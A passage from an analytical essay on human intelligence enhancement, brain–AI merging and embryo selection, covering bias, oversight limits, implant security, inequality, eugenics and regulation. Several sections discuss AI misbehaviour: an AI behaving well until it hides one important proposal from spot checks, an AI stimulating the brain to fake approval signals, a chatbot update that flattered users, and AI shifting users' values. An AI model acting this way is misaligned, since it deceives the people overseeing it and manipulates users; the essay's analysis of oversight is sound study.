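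Clearer information helps too. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people in Britain a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but supplying the percentages reduced it substantially. People apparently fall back on their beliefs when the right answer takes effort to find. Enhanced people would find more answers easily, which should help. But they would presumably also take on harder questions, where the answers would again be unclear enough to let them believe what they liked.

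### Rising test scores and falling violence

Persson and Savulescu claimed that moral teaching has improved people much more slowly than education has increased their knowledge. The journalist Ronald Bailey disputes this in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. Americans' average IQ rose by about 22 points between 1932 and 2002, part of a worldwide rise called the Flynn effect. Meanwhile, international conflicts fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. England's murder rate has fallen from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6.

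These figures are good evidence that higher scores need not bring more everyday violence, but poor evidence that higher scores made people peaceful. Most of the fall in English murders came before IQ tests existed. A comparison that begins in the 1950s also leaves out the Second World War, which killed more people than any other war and took place during the 70 years in which American scores rose by 22 points.

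It isn't clear how much intelligence rose either. By the standards of 2002, the average American of 1932 would have had an IQ of 78, and hardly anyone believes that half the adults then were as limited as that score implies. Scores rose most on abstract puzzles, and people who had spent longer at school were more used to that kind of question. Incomes, trade and the number of democracies grew over the same period, and any of them could have reduced violence.

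Recent history fits the argument less well. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Most were civil wars, which Bailey's count of international conflicts leaves out. Large wars are so rare, and vary so much in size, that a few quiet decades are weak evidence that war is declining. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

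Bailey's figures also don't measure the danger that worries Persson and Savulescu. Even if a country had almost no murders, a single mistake could still lead it into a nuclear war.

### What the most able people choose to work on

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, wants people to become more intelligent before anyone builds advanced AI. But in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he gives a reason to expect less from this than he once did. He assumes that his own IQ is 145 and estimates that about 11 million people score higher, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. He cites the mathematician Terence Tao as one who isn't. Ten years ago one could say that these people had never thought about AI, but that explanation no longer works. Dai concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and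 act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, more intelligence might create harder strategic problems without helping anyone solve them.

The figure of 11 million is probably too high. Another commenter pointed out that it is based on test norms from rich, healthy countries, applied to the whole world. Dai's revised estimates range from 1 million to 7.5 million, and the argument works about as well with those.

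A bigger difficulty is that "almost none" is compatible with a strong link to intelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people work full time on catastrophic risks from AI and that half of them have IQs above 145. Then 1 in 22,000 of the 11 million people above that level would do this work, compared with 1 in 16 million of everyone else. Very intelligent people would be about 750 times as likely as others to do it, even though almost none of them did. Testing Dai's claim would require comparing such rates and allowing for the small number of jobs in the field and the technical training they require.

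Dai is still right that intelligence isn't enough. Many able people know the arguments about AI risk but work on something else because they disagree with the arguments, prefer their own subject or can earn more elsewhere. Recognizing a danger also doesn't settle what to do about it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason to start companies that build it.

Benson-Tilsen calls the question of how competent people would be after enhancement "probably my most salient crux". The fullest reply to the objection is in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, which argues that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding. Someone who has a feel for exponential growth will be frightened by the first thousand cases of an epidemic, while others won't be until the hospitals are full. Similarly, more intelligent AI researchers might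 realize sooner that they were building something they couldn't control.

Benson-Tilsen admits that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Most people would recoil from a needle just used on someone with HIV, although they can't see the virus, because they understand how it spreads. A deeper understanding of AI might make its risks feel as real.

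This is plausible where experts agree about how the danger works, as they do about HIV. It is less convincing for AI, because able researchers still disagree about how likely disaster is. That disagreement allows the bias Stanovich measured to affect people's judgment, especially if their salaries depend on the answer.

### What would need separate attention

The parts of wisdom most likely to improve with intelligence are foresight, at least where people can check their predictions, and the ability to stick to long-term agreements that benefit everyone in them. People probably need something besides intelligence to be fair to opponents, care about strangers, and work on a neglected problem when another one pays better.

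Wisdom may come partly with age. In 2010 Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked Americans of different ages to discuss stories about social conflicts. Older people were better at considering several points of view and admitting the limits of their knowledge, although they did worse on tests of quick reasoning. The study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following them as they aged, so the generations may differ for reasons other than age. But if experience matters, a highly enhanced 25-year-old might have the technical ability of a great scientist long before acquiring the judgement of an ordinary 60-year-old.

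Embryo selection can't easily increase wisdom, because it works only for traits researchers can measure. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that there is no "WQ test" for wisdom, but thinks wisdom may be easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen also puts a high value on good parenting and the society in which enhanced children would grow up.

Ordinary institutions could prevent some unwise decisions without waiting for people to become wiser. A laboratory can have reviewers judge an experiment's design before they know its results, and pay an outsider to argue that a project is too dangerous. The evidence on bias suggests that very intelligent people need such rules about as much as everyone else. They may also be good at getting around the rules, so the outsider should be as capable as the people being checked.

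## Whether merging would keep people in control of AI

Merging would probably not keep people in control of an AI much more capable than they are. A brain interface would let them instruct the AI more quickly, but they would still have to understand what it proposed, and the company that made the AI could still change it. Merging would also create new dangers, because an AI connected to someone's brain could alter the wishes it is supposed to serve.

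### The case for merging

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the best-known case for merging in a short essay, *The Merge* (2017). He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves and thought that probably nothing could stop this. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so humans and AI should form a single team. Otherwise humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", and he used the word for anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot.

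Elon Musk feared that AI would treat people as people have treated other primates, which he said now live in "small corners of the world" (quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*). In 2017 he said that an AI tightly joined to a person wouldn't be "other", because it would be part of that person. In April 2026 he told a court in California that Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

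The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will merge with AI. When he joined the start-up Subsense in September 2026, he said that smartphones slow people's access to AI and that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers" (Oreskovic). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he had defined humanity as the species that tries to extend its reach beyond its current limits. By that definition, people who merge with AI would still be human.

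Put together, the argument has three steps:

1. AI will become far more capable than any unaided person.
2. People who join with AI will share its abilities, and so keep pace with it.
3. They will keep their human values, and the AI they have joined will serve those values.

Musk no longer seems to rely on merging to keep people in control. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), recorded less than three months after his testimony, he said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He thought humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten years, and recommended making sure that AI has good values. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October he was saying that serving as a biological bootloader could count as success. Altman's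 essay had presented merging as a way to avoid that fate.

Altman still expects a merge. He wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*), and he has co-founded Merge Labs to work on it. The company raised $252 million in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI. Its founders told the newsletter Core Memory that they plan to add proteins to neurons to make the neurons' activity easier to detect, then read the brain with ultrasound. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* says that most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a form usable in a medical device. The company intends to start with patients and eventually sell to as many people as possible.

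OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge Labs' mission as maximizing "human ability, agency, and experience". Alex Blania, another founder, wants people to have more imagination and understand things better. These are good reasons to want such a device, but apart from the word "agency" they have little to do with controlling a superintelligence.

### Keeping pace

The second step fails if any of the work has to wait for the person. In the earlier table of shared tasks, a project went 50 times faster if 1% of it had to pass through a person and AI did the rest 100 times faster. If AI becomes 10,000 times faster than a person, the project goes only 99 times faster, or 196 times faster with an implant that doubles the person's speed. An AI working alone would be 10,000 times faster, so the merged person falls further behind it as AI improves.

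People merged with AI could catch up with AI working alone by handing over the last 1% of the work, but then they would no longer be taking part. A company or an army competing with others would be under pressure to do that. Governments could forbid AI from working without a person, but a government able to enforce such a rule could also limit AI to a level that people can supervise without brain implants.

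Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without fusing with machines. Even if merged people couldn't match AI, they might at least understand it better than other people do, which would make them better supervisors.

### Which part makes the plans

Musk has an answer to the worry that the more intelligent part of a merged mind would take over. In the 2017 interview, which Bashkansky quotes, he compared the AI's relationship with the cortex to the cortex's relationship with the limbic system. The cortex does much of the brain's reasoning, and the limbic system is involved in emotion and drives. People spend a lot of clever thought on getting food, sex and status, so a less intelligent part of a mind can apparently set goals for a more intelligent one.

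Neuroscientists consider this division of the brain crude, but the bigger problem with comparing it to a merger with AI is that the two parts evolved together. They grow from the same genes and die together, so evolution would have favored brains in which they work toward the same ends. An AI that a company trained on other data has no such history with its user. Even in the brain, the cortex sometimes overrides the other part's drives, as when people diet or take vows of celibacy.

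Bashkansky's imagined day in 2027 shows how planning could move to the AI without anyone deciding that it should. The user's headband automatically sends thoughts to an AI agent. While making coffee, the user briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day. In response, the AI decides that a chart needs updating before the user shows it to anyone, and assigns the work to another agent.

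In the same forecast, the headband sends encoded brain activity straight to the AI by 2030, without first turning it into text. That would let people share mental images, but it would also remove the readable record of what they had asked for. Bashkansky describes the whole vision as one that keeps a human in the loop. A wrong guess about a chart does little harm. But if the AI were placing trades or ordering chemicals, nobody could say afterwards whether the user had requested them.

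### Approving 360 proposals an hour

Suppose the user turns off automatic sending and instead spends ten seconds deciding whether to approve each proposal. That is 2,880 proposals in an eight-hour day. Suppose also that the user would reject 1 in 100 after a full check, but catches only a quarter of those in a ten-second check. About 22 bad proposals would then go through each day. If a full check takes five minutes, fully checking one day's proposals would take 30 working days.

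A faster interface makes this slightly worse, because the user needs more time to think and the implant only speeds up the answer. If giving the answer takes one of the ten seconds, an implant that made answers instantaneous would raise the rate to 400 proposals an hour, and about 24 bad ones would go through each day.

A sensible user would let the AI handle minor matters alone and fully check only the 80 most serious proposals each day. But at this speed, only the AI can decide which proposals are serious. The user could spend 50 minutes a day testing its sorting by checking 10 of the other 2,800 at random. If the AI has wrongly labeled 1 in 100 of those as minor, the user has about a 10% chance of finding an example on any one day and an 87% chance within 20 working days. Random checks are therefore good at revealing repeated mislabeling, but they offer almost no protection against an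 AI that behaves well until it hides a single important proposal, because the chance of catching that one is 1 in 280.

A person can accept advice they can't check and still make the decision themselves. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can find out how earlier patients fared, ask a second surgeon, or refuse. Mathematicians could trust the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it because the proof checker Lean, not Claude, had checked every step. In both cases, the evidence comes from outside the adviser. A person merged with AI who has evidence like that is still deciding. But if the same AI supplies the advice, the record of its past success and the person's feeling of confidence, the person's approval seems to add little.

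People also lose more by overruling AI as it improves. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI is better than the person, adding the person tends to make the results worse, so someone who only wants the best results should stop overruling it.

### Who can change the AI, and who can read the brain

A person who merged with an AI would control only the human half of the combined system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and none of them had chosen the change. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after users complained. Those users could at least compare the chatbot's answers with their own opinions. That would be harder if the answers came as flashes of intuition, as they do in Bashkansky's forecast for 2035.

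Depending on a company is riskier when its product is inside the body. Vance points out that Noland Arbaugh, as Neuralink's first patient, necessarily received the worst implant it will ever make. Replacing it would require another operation. Around 2020 the American firm Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas, leaving more than 350 people with ageing devices in their eyes. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of coming seizures. Its maker ran out of money in 2013 and she had to have it removed, although she had offered to buy it. She told researchers that she had become one with the device and felt she had lost part of herself.

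Attackers might also tamper with brain implants. In 2017 American regulators announced that about 465,000 pacemakers needed new software because someone nearby could have sent them commands, though nobody is known to have done so. A hacked implant that only reads the brain could leak its owner's thoughts or send false instructions to the AI. One that also stimulates the brain could affect mood or behaviour directly.

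Implants can already decode some private thought, though how much they could reveal depends on where they sit in the brain. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that four people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The decoder could also pick up numbers that participants were silently counting, though nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. The team then kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password phrase, which it recognized more than 98% of the time. This protects well against accidental leaks, but it wouldn't stop a company or government that controls the software.

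### Values that shift

An AI can change what someone thinks without being connected to their brain. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side, without telling them. Those people's essays moved toward that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey right afterwards. Many hadn't noticed the bias. The effect may have faded after the survey, but a person merged with an AI would be using it all day.

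Stimulating the brain can also change a person's tastes. In 2014, Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch patient who became devoted to Johnny Cash's music after doctors implanted electrodes to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder. He went back to his old favourites whenever the stimulation stopped. This is only one case, and the change was harmless and unintended.

Small changes can add up without any of them seeming important. If 1% of what a person cares about changed each month, the person would barely differ from the month before, but only 30% of the original concerns would remain after ten years (0.99¹²⁰). People change over ten years anyway. The danger is that a company, or an AI with its own aims, could choose how they change.

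### When the merged person is the danger

Even if merging keeps people in control of AI, it can give an AI's abilities to someone like Shoko Asahara. Vinge's fear of amplified people with ordinary human instincts applies here, as does the earlier calculation of how risk grows with the number of people capable of mass destruction.

Merging would make it harder to respond when an AI turns out to be dangerous. The maker of an ordinary AI model can withdraw it, inspect it or retrain it. But a merged person has rights, and removing the AI from their head could require surgery without consent. Inspecting it could mean reading their thoughts. A court might order either in an extreme case, but it would act far more slowly than an engineer shutting down a server.

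### Joining an AI that isn't aligned

People can benefit from an aligned AI through a screen, so merging with it adds convenience rather than safety. Connecting a misaligned AI to someone's brain gives it a new way to manipulate them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake.

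Merging would therefore have to make the AI better aligned than it would otherwise be. Strad, a newcomer to the subject writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it might, because the aims of an AI that was part of us would be tied to ours more strongly than programming could tie them. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it. Brain signals may well reveal what people want more accurately than typed instructions do. But an AI could have accurate information about what people want without sharing their aims, as a swindler can.

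Training an AI on brain signals could even backfire. If developers rewarded it for signals of approval, an AI that could stimulate the brain might learn to score well by producing those signals directly. Such stimulation can be strongly rewarding. In the 1950s, rats with electrodes in certain parts of their brains pressed a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate themselves.

Merging also wouldn't control AI that nobody has merged with. An unaligned system in a data centre would be as dangerous as before, and according to the speed calculation above, it would have the advantage.

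Supporters can reply that people would merge in small steps, starting with a headband, and could stop if something went wrong. The ChatGPT episode supports this, since users quickly noticed the flattery and the company reversed the change. But that change was sudden, and Altman writes in his own essay that "gradual processes are hard to notice". He also admits that he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms on his phone and computer pushed him to do.

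Besides noticing, people must still be able and willing to withdraw. The Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI than they had before they started using it, which suggests that skills can fade within months. Pressure from colleagues matters too. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix said at the 2026 TED conference that someone at work would get a brain chip first and others would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, before giving in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, in an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026).

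Some precautions would make the reply stronger. Users could write down what they value before they start, spend a week without the device every few months, and let a friend who has never used one compare how they are with and without it. These precautions would work reasonably well for someone wearing a headband but would hardly work for someone who had replaced part of their brain.

### Whether the same person would survive

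The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that deep merging might end the person it was meant to enhance. Many enthusiasts, including Kurzweil, think a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can run on different machines. They need a view like this to believe anyone could survive being copied into a computer. But enhancement changes the pattern. If someone replaced enough of their memory and reasoning with something better, the enthusiasts' own theory implies that the original person might be gone, with a more intelligent successor in their place. On the rival view that a person is a living brain, replacing most of the brain would also be fatal.

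Schneider doesn't claim to know which theory is right, so she recommends caution. Merging wouldn't settle the question, because a successor with the original person's memories would sincerely report having survived either way.

Philosophers of personal identity have offered two main replies. In the first, from 2010, David Chalmers imagined someone replacing 1% of their brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems odd to say that they die in any particular month, so they have probably survived after 100 months. This is a good answer to the worry that a person can't survive losing their living brain tissue, but it doesn't address whether they would survive a change in the brain's pattern. Chalmers's circuits work exactly as the old neurons did, while enhancement is meant to make the brain work differently.

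Derek Parfit's reply, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), goes further. He thought that what matters in survival is the connection between earlier and later stages of a life through memories, intentions and character, rather than strict identity. These connections come in degrees. A woman of 60 is only weakly connected to herself at 10, yet few people regard growing up as a kind of death, so on this view deep merging needn't be death either. But someone who kept only 30% of what they cared about would have lost much of what Parfit thought mattered, and anyone who argues for merging as a way to carry human values forward has to take that loss seriously.

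### Torres's objection to the aim

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, objects to merging even if it works. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those meant to replace it. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. Torres argues that uploaded minds, which would have no bodies and could share memories at will, would be a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* likewise concludes that even the outcome Altman considers good would end our species.

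In a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), Torres distinguishes people in Silicon Valley who think our species should be replaced from those who think its survival won't matter much once posthumans exist. Torres also asks who would own the computers running digital minds, and expects billionaires to keep everyone else out.

Some of Torres's argument goes further than the evidence. Torres writes that, by Altman's own account, people left behind will be enslaved and then eliminated, but Altman predicted conflict, not enslavement or elimination. As a sign that merging has begun, Torres reports that two-thirds of a class of 350 students knew a classmate who had used AI to write an entire assignment, but a few well-known cheats could produce that result. Uploading would end the species only if everyone did it, or if those who declined had no descendants.

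The objection is stronger against the claim that people will be free to decline. Phoenix expects holdouts to give in, and Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing "and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people". That description fits a headband that anyone can take off, but not a merge that people must join to keep their jobs, even if everyone who merges is glad of it afterwards.

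## What happens if only some people or states are enhanced

People who refused enhancement or couldn't afford it would have to live alongside people who had it. The gains embryo selection offers now would add a little to the inequality that money already causes. If enhancement raised IQ by 30 points or more, 1% of families could produce most of a country's ablest people, and everyone else, including rival governments, would have reason to worry.

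### Who would make up the top thousandth

Suppose some parents use a method that raises their children's IQs by a fixed amount on average without changing the spread of scores, and that these children would otherwise have had average IQs as a group. The table shows what share of the top 0.1% of the next generation by IQ would be enhanced.

| Average gain | If 1% of parents use it | If 50% of parents use it |
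| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 3% | 76% |
| 10 points | 7% | 91% |
| 30 points | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 50 points | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

In the United States, the top thousandth of a year's births by IQ is about 3,600 children. If 1% of parents used a method that raised their child's IQ by 5 points, about 100 of the 3,600 would be children whose parents used it, compared with 36 if the method had no effect. If it raised IQ by 30 points, the number would be about 2,600.

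Parents who pay for enhancement probably won't be average. If their children would have had an average IQ of 105 without it, a 5-point gain raises that to 110, and they make up 7% of the top thousandth. They would have made up 3% without enhancement, so the technology accounts for only part of their share.

The uptake in the 50% column is a long way off for any method that needs IVF. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, so reaching half of parents would require about 19 times as many IVF births.

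When other children are enhanced, an unenhanced child keeps the same ability but ranks lower. If half of parents used a method that raised their children's IQ by 10 points, an unenhanced child's chance of reaching the top thousandth would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,700. That drop matters a lot to someone competing for a university place, but very little to someone who needs a new medicine.

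### Families that keep their advantage

Leaders of three gene-therapy societies warned in May 2025 that genetically enhancing only a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution, Undark reports. Whether anything like that happens depends largely on whether enhanced people mostly marry each other.

A child inherits, on average, half of each parent's genetic gain. Suppose a family adds 5 IQ points by embryo selection in every generation. If its members always marry unenhanced people, its total gain over four generations is 5, 7.5, 8.8 and 9.4, and it never passes 10. If they marry only into families doing the same, the gain is 5, 10, 15 and 20, and it keeps growing at least until useful genetic variation starts to run out. So with today's methods, a hereditary class would need about a century of strict intermarriage to gain 20 points, while strong enhancement could exceed that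 in one generation.

On rough figures, rich parents who buy embryo selection give their child little or no more income than if they had invested the money for the child. Herasight charges $50,000, according to the Guardian journalist Hannah Devlin. In 2007 the economist Jay Zagorsky found that each extra IQ point was associated with roughly $230 to $620 more income a year for Americans in their forties, or very roughly $400 to $1,100 in today's money. At that rate, five extra points would bring $2,000 to $5,500 a year. If the parents instead invested the $50,000 at birth and earned 4% a year above inflation, their child would have about $133,000 at 25, which would yield about $5,300 a year.

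That would change if a method added 50 points for $100,000, the rough price suggested earlier for iterated selection. Extending Zagorsky's figures that far is risky, but doing so gives an estimated $20,000 to $55,000 a year in extra income, compared with about $10,700 from investing the money. Enhanced families could then easily afford to enhance the next generation, and other families would fall further behind.

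### A group that nobody else can check

Tax inspectors, police and journalists have to understand harmful behaviour before they can stop it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the concern that society would be worse at this with very intelligent people, because it would struggle to tell when they were lying, mistaken or overconfident. The first people to be enhanced might also form a close community whose members think alike, making the same mistakes and failing to correct one another. The rest of society might trust them too much, or stop believing it can influence the future and give up trying to restrain them. Persecuting them could be just as bad, since people treated as enemies have less reason to care about the common good.

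History suggests that a ruling minority needs institutions more than intelligence. Around 1900, about 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service administered well over 200 million people for Britain. They relied on an army, a legal system that reserved the top posts almost entirely for them, and the cooperation of many Indian soldiers, clerks and princes, not on any innate superiority. A few thousand brilliant 25-year-olds without money, office or weapons couldn't do the same. They would become dangerous if they took over the institutions meant to supervise them.

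Embryo selection gives everyone else about 25 years to prepare. Merging with AI might give no warning, because a company could switch on a much more capable system for a few hundred chosen users in a day.

### Governments that fear falling behind

Strong enhancement could let a small country compete with a large one. If a state with 30,000 births a year, slightly fewer than Singapore, raised every child's IQ by 30 points, about 4,100 of those children would score above 146. That is more than the 3,600 such children born each year in the United States. With a 5-point gain, the number would be about 90, too few to worry a rival.

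The cost of developing strong genetic enhancement wouldn't stop a government. A comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make it technically possible within five or ten years. A reply suggests that a small, advanced state might allow the work. Both are guesses by enthusiasts, but even at ten times the estimate, the work would cost less than an aircraft carrier.

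Such a race would be slower than the nuclear one. A government that learned of a rival's program five years after it began could have its own first enhanced cohort five years after the rival's, unless secrecy delayed it further. Other countries would also benefit from many of the enhanced people's discoveries, as they do from each other's vaccines.

Governments might act on rumours, however, because satellites can't show how many embryos another country has enhanced. In 2013 the magazine Vice ran an interview headlined "China Is Engineering Genius Babies". The project behind it, at the Chinese company BGI, produced no babies. It was looking for genetic variants linked to intelligence in DNA from about 2,000 very able people, many of them American.

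*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that a government might hurry its work on advanced AI out of fear if a rival were enhancing people and not sharing the method. That seems right to me, because AI is the only response that could produce results before the rival's enhanced children grew up. A slow and fairly safe race to enhance people would then have set off a faster and more dangerous race to build AI.

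### Open access, and why it would start narrow

If everyone can be enhanced, the people who would have to stop misuse of enhancement gain as much as those who might misuse it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access for different reasons. Keeping a method from most people seems largely unworkable and morally fraught, and the case for enhancement is stronger if it would reduce the danger from AI even when anyone can have it. The essay accepts that developers needn't share a method as soon as it works.

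Wide access to enhancement would make a ruling clique less likely, but it would do so by putting dangerous abilities in far more hands. If 1% of parents used a method that raised IQ by 30 points, a country would eventually have about 2.4 times as many people with IQs above 146 as before. If half of parents used it, there would be about 70 times as many. In the earlier example of a weapon that requires that level of ability, the yearly risk would then rise from 0.1% to about 7%. To bring it back down, defenders would have to stop all but one attack in 70, which an abler majority might manage.

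Access will probably be limited at first, whatever anyone intends. Testing embryos for half of American births at Herasight's price would cost $90 billion a year, not including IVF. The price of the analysis should fall, but IVF would still require hormone injections and an operation to collect eggs.

Public reluctance may be a smaller obstacle. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of 1,467 Americans studied were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Opinion can also change quickly. Bostrom's slides *Genetic Interventions* show that the share of Americans who would use IVF if infertile rose from 18% in 1969 to 53% after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Even so, IVF took more than four decades to reach 2.6% of births.

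Safety is another reason to enhance only a few people at first. Doctors should try a strong method on a few children before offering it to millions, but if they wait until those children are adults, the first group will have a 20-year head start. Choosing the children by lottery among volunteers would at least stop that group from being the children of the rich.

### Eugenics and coercion

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving humanity by breeding, and governments soon used force to pursue it. More than 30 American states passed sterilization laws, starting with Indiana in 1907, and doctors sterilized over 60,000 people under them. In 1927 the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, whom officials called feeble-minded. The officials had also judged her baby daughter deficient, but the girl later made her school's honour roll. Nazi Germany sterilized about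 400,000 people and went on to murder at least 200,000 disabled people.

Governments were still interested in breeding for ability after 1945. In 1984 Singapore gave the children of graduate mothers priority for school places, and offered poor women with little education S$10,000 to be sterilized after one or two children. The school scheme was so unpopular that the government dropped it within a year or so.

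Critics think commercial embryo selection belongs to the history of eugenics. The science writer Philip Ball makes the charge in his title, *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*. Robert Sparrow's *A not so new eugenics* argues more carefully against Harris and Savulescu, who hold that parents have a moral duty to enhance their children. Sparrow replies that judging enhancement purely by its consequences leads to a world much like the one the old eugenicists wanted. For instance, if a child's extra intelligence benefits everybody, the government has a reason to pressure parents who refuse enhancement.

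Defenders of embryo selection answer that parents are choosing for their own families and that nobody is sterilized. *Against Designer-ish Babies* (Pelliccioni, 2026) rejects this defense, but reports that The Economist made it in 2026, arguing that parents just want to give their children the best chance. Defenders can also argue that a government that bans embryo selection is itself controlling how people reproduce.

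The defenders are right that force and contempt made the old eugenics monstrous, and a couple can choose between their own embryos without either. But parents can lose much of their freedom even when no law compels them. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the typical user of gene editing may be reluctant. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses screening firms of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

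### What the law restrains when people can travel

**Embryo selection.** No US federal law stops firms from selling IQ predictions for embryos. British law allows embryo testing only for listed purposes, and intelligence isn't one of them. The British fertility regulator's paper *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing* (Mincheva, 2026) adds that patients can't avoid the ban by having the analysis done abroad and using the results to choose an embryo in Britain.

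Some British patients have used data-protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data, sent it to an American firm, and then asked their clinic for a particular embryo. Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* points out that a clinic can't easily enforce the ban if patients don't explain their choice. Cristina Hickman, who founded a London clinic, doubts that a judge would make a patient accept a different embryo. The regulator's chief executive accepts that nothing stops a British couple from having the whole treatment overseas. The child would have ordinary genes from both parents, so no later test could reveal the selection. The ban therefore stops British clinics from advertising the service but leaves it available to people who can afford to go elsewhere.

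**Heritable gene editing.** In the United States, a rider that Congress must renew in yearly federal spending bills prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. The ban was still in force in September 2026, when *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that the start-up Origin Genomics hoped to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. The company's founder, Cathy Tie, has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against such editing.

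Other firms have looked abroad. Undark reports that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates. It also reports that Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a conference that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. The three gene-therapy societies think it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks.

Criminal penalties can curb heritable gene editing where a government wants to enforce them. China sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes, and patent restrictions like this may reach further than one country's criminal law. Neither penalties nor patents would stop a government that wanted the work done.

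**Neurotechnology.** In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on devices that read or alter the nervous system. It says that:

- rules on enhancement should not worsen inequality;
- healthy children should not use the devices to improve their performance;
- workers should use them only if they choose to, and be able to stop at any time.

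These rules are sensible, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that they aren't legally binding. The United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, has also given notice that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

Medical-device law has more force. A firm needs the FDA's permission to sell an implant, though once the agency approves one for patients, American doctors may generally use it for other purposes. European Union rules already cover equipment that stimulates the brain from outside the skull, even when healthy people buy it. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly wants binding law on brain–computer interfaces as well as ethical guidelines. Implants are easier to control than embryos because they show up on a scan and need repairs and updates. Headbands are easy to carry across borders,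 and people can use a foreign AI service without traveling.

### Early signs of danger

The size of the gain matters more than the number of buyers at first, so the clearest warning would be healthy children born anywhere from iterated selection or from hundreds of edits. Other signs would show up sooner:

- Scientists stop publishing better predictors of intelligence, or governments classify them or restrict their export.
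- The price falls, but nearly all the buyers are still rich.
- Schools, employers or insurers start asking whether someone is enhanced, or penalize parents who declined.
- Governments tie free enhancement to military or state service, or keep registers of enhanced people.
- AI companies reserve their most capable brain-linked systems for their own staff or for one government.

Most American IVF clinics already report their results to a professional society, which could now start asking them which patients buy IQ predictions for their embryos and what those patients earn. If the top tenth of earners still made most of the purchases after ten years of falling prices, cost alone would no longer explain the gap, and governments that wanted open access would have to pay for more than the test.

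## How to weigh the gains against the dangers

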